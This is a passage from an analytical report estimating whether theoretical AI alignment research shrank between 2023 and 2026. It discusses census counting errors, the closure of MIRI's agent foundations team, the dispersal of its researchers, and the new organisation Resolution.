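All of this assumes that the errors in the two years are unrelated. If whoever compiles the counts misses university philosophers every year, or always counts students as full-time staff, some of the error cancels in the comparison between years. The table shows the threshold for different correlations between the errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

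| Correlation between the two years' errors | Smallest fall that stands out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 44% |
| 0.8 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 23% |

The narrow fall of 45% is barely detectable at a correlation of 0.5, and the broad fall of 31% is detectable only if the correlation is at least about 0.8.

The 2023 and 2025 figures come from the same table, so they share nearly all their errors. If McAleese undercounted ARC by one person, both figures are one too low and the difference between them is unaffected. This doesn't make the 45% fall reliable, because the fall comes entirely from MIRI's row and the comparison leaves out any real change at the other four groups. MIRI's team certainly closed, but knowing that the errors are shared doesn't help establish how many researchers it had in 2023 or how much work they did afterwards, and both remain uncertain.

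Errors that change from year to year make comparisons worse. A change in who compiles the figures, a longer list of organisations or a different rule for counting students can each produce an apparent trend. The agenda reviews have this problem too, and their ranges are far wider than 30%, so they can't make the comparison reliable.

### Absolute loss, relative loss or dispersal

Capacity has shrunk in absolute terms if it means paid posts at organisations devoted to theory. MIRI's leaders chose to stop funding the field's best-known agent foundations team, and FHI closed in the same year. MIRI spent $7.7 million in total in 2020, when it was only starting to scale back its alignment research, while identifiable grants for conceptual work in 2025 came to about $3 million. These figures aren't directly comparable, because MIRI had other expenses and many theorists' salaries don't appear in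 grants, but they are consistent with the loss of a large employer.

Some theorists also stop doing theory without any organisation closing, as Alex Turner and Alex Cloud seem to have done when they moved from shard theory to an experimental training method.

The commenter on *PSA* who thought that theoretical alignment was "in a slump" gave a reason why more people might make the same choice. Five years earlier, the commenter wrote, people assumed that building human-level AI would require fundamental insights into intelligence, and hoped that these would also show how to steer the AI. Developers then made rapid progress with more computing power, more data and a lot of trial and error. On this view, alignment researchers will also make progress by asking narrow questions about current models, and it isn't obvious what a general theory would add.

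This could explain a decline, but it doesn't show how large the decline was. It also differs from MIRI's reason for closing its team, which was that theory would take too long. Some people who have returned to the work share that worry. Gillen thinks agent foundations is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and ranks efforts to delay superintelligence above most technical safety research. Researchers can lose confidence in their field while their number stays the same, and a forum where they discuss their doubts will make the field look smaller.

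Resolution's founders drew nearly the opposite conclusion from recent progress in AI. They argue that models can now help prove theorems, and that proofs are a better way to check automated work than running more experiments. If more funders agree with them, this progress could bring more people into theory, even though it made theory look irrelevant to some.

The evidence that the share has fallen is more consistent. Both definitions give a lower share in the 2025 census than in 2023, and agent foundations' share of published safety papers fell even more steeply over a longer period. The share still falls, from 2.5% to 2.3%, under the adjustments that turned the narrow decline into a small increase, from 13 FTEs in 2023 to 14 in 2025, with the field's totals changed to match.

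Recovering the old share would take much more hiring than recovering the old number. If the field grew by 21% after the 2025 census, it would have about 731 FTEs in 2026. A narrow total of 22 would match the 2023 number but make up only 3.0% of the field. To return to its old share of 4.2%, theory would need 31 FTEs, 19 more than in the 2025 census.

Dispersal best explains the period from 2024 to 2026, at least for the people who can be followed by name. They lost a shared employer but kept working, so a census of organisations shows a loss while an agenda review still lists them. Grants to individuals such as John Wentworth and David Lorell show that independent work could attract substantial funding, although Demski's experience shows that the money didn't always arrive quickly.

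Some observers thought the split might be good for the research. One commenter on the newsletter had drafted an open letter urging MIRI to keep the team, but changed position after talking to its members, reasoning that they could raise their own money and set their own agendas instead of working for an organisation that wasn't hopeful about their work. The commenter was helping them find a legal umbrella and expected this to work for most of them, though the group hadn't agreed on a leader or an agenda. Another commenter saw no reason to force either on them.

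Resolution then formed its team, which partly reversed the dispersal. A census would count Demski and Garrabrant in 2023, miss them in 2025, and count them again in late 2026 if it split Resolution by team. It would show a collapse and a recovery, even though the two researchers had spent most of that time on closely related problems.

### Experience and continuity

FTE counts also don't reflect experience. Suppose ten theorists have eight years of experience each, or 80 in total. If five people with one year each replace five of them, the group still has 10 FTEs, but its combined experience falls to 45 years. Training programmes can therefore keep a headcount steady while a field loses people who know which ideas have already failed.

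This is more serious because the groups are small. If Resolution hired one of CORAL's 2 FTEs, CORAL would shrink by half, but the field's total would stay the same. Resolution says that experienced researchers who can help found new teams are scarce, and accepts that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting them. Its launch plan had no place for researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, but the Agent Foundations team intends to take interns and junior researchers once it has recruited more experienced people.

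Continuity can suffer even when nobody leaves the field. Resolution argues for a single large organisation because its teams can exchange ideas constantly. Separate groups that shared ideas only every six months would do so about four times in the two years between MIRI's closure and the new team. Demski and Garrabrant may have talked far more often than that, but they no longer had an institution to keep them together, pay them both and train their successors.

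A researcher's work can also become more visible after they leave an institute. Demski had felt burned out by highly secretive work at MIRI, thought secrecy slowed research down, and planned to write more on public forums and hold more open research calls. Someone counting posts might find that Demski became more productive in the second half of 2024, just as the organisation census stopped counting Demski's work.
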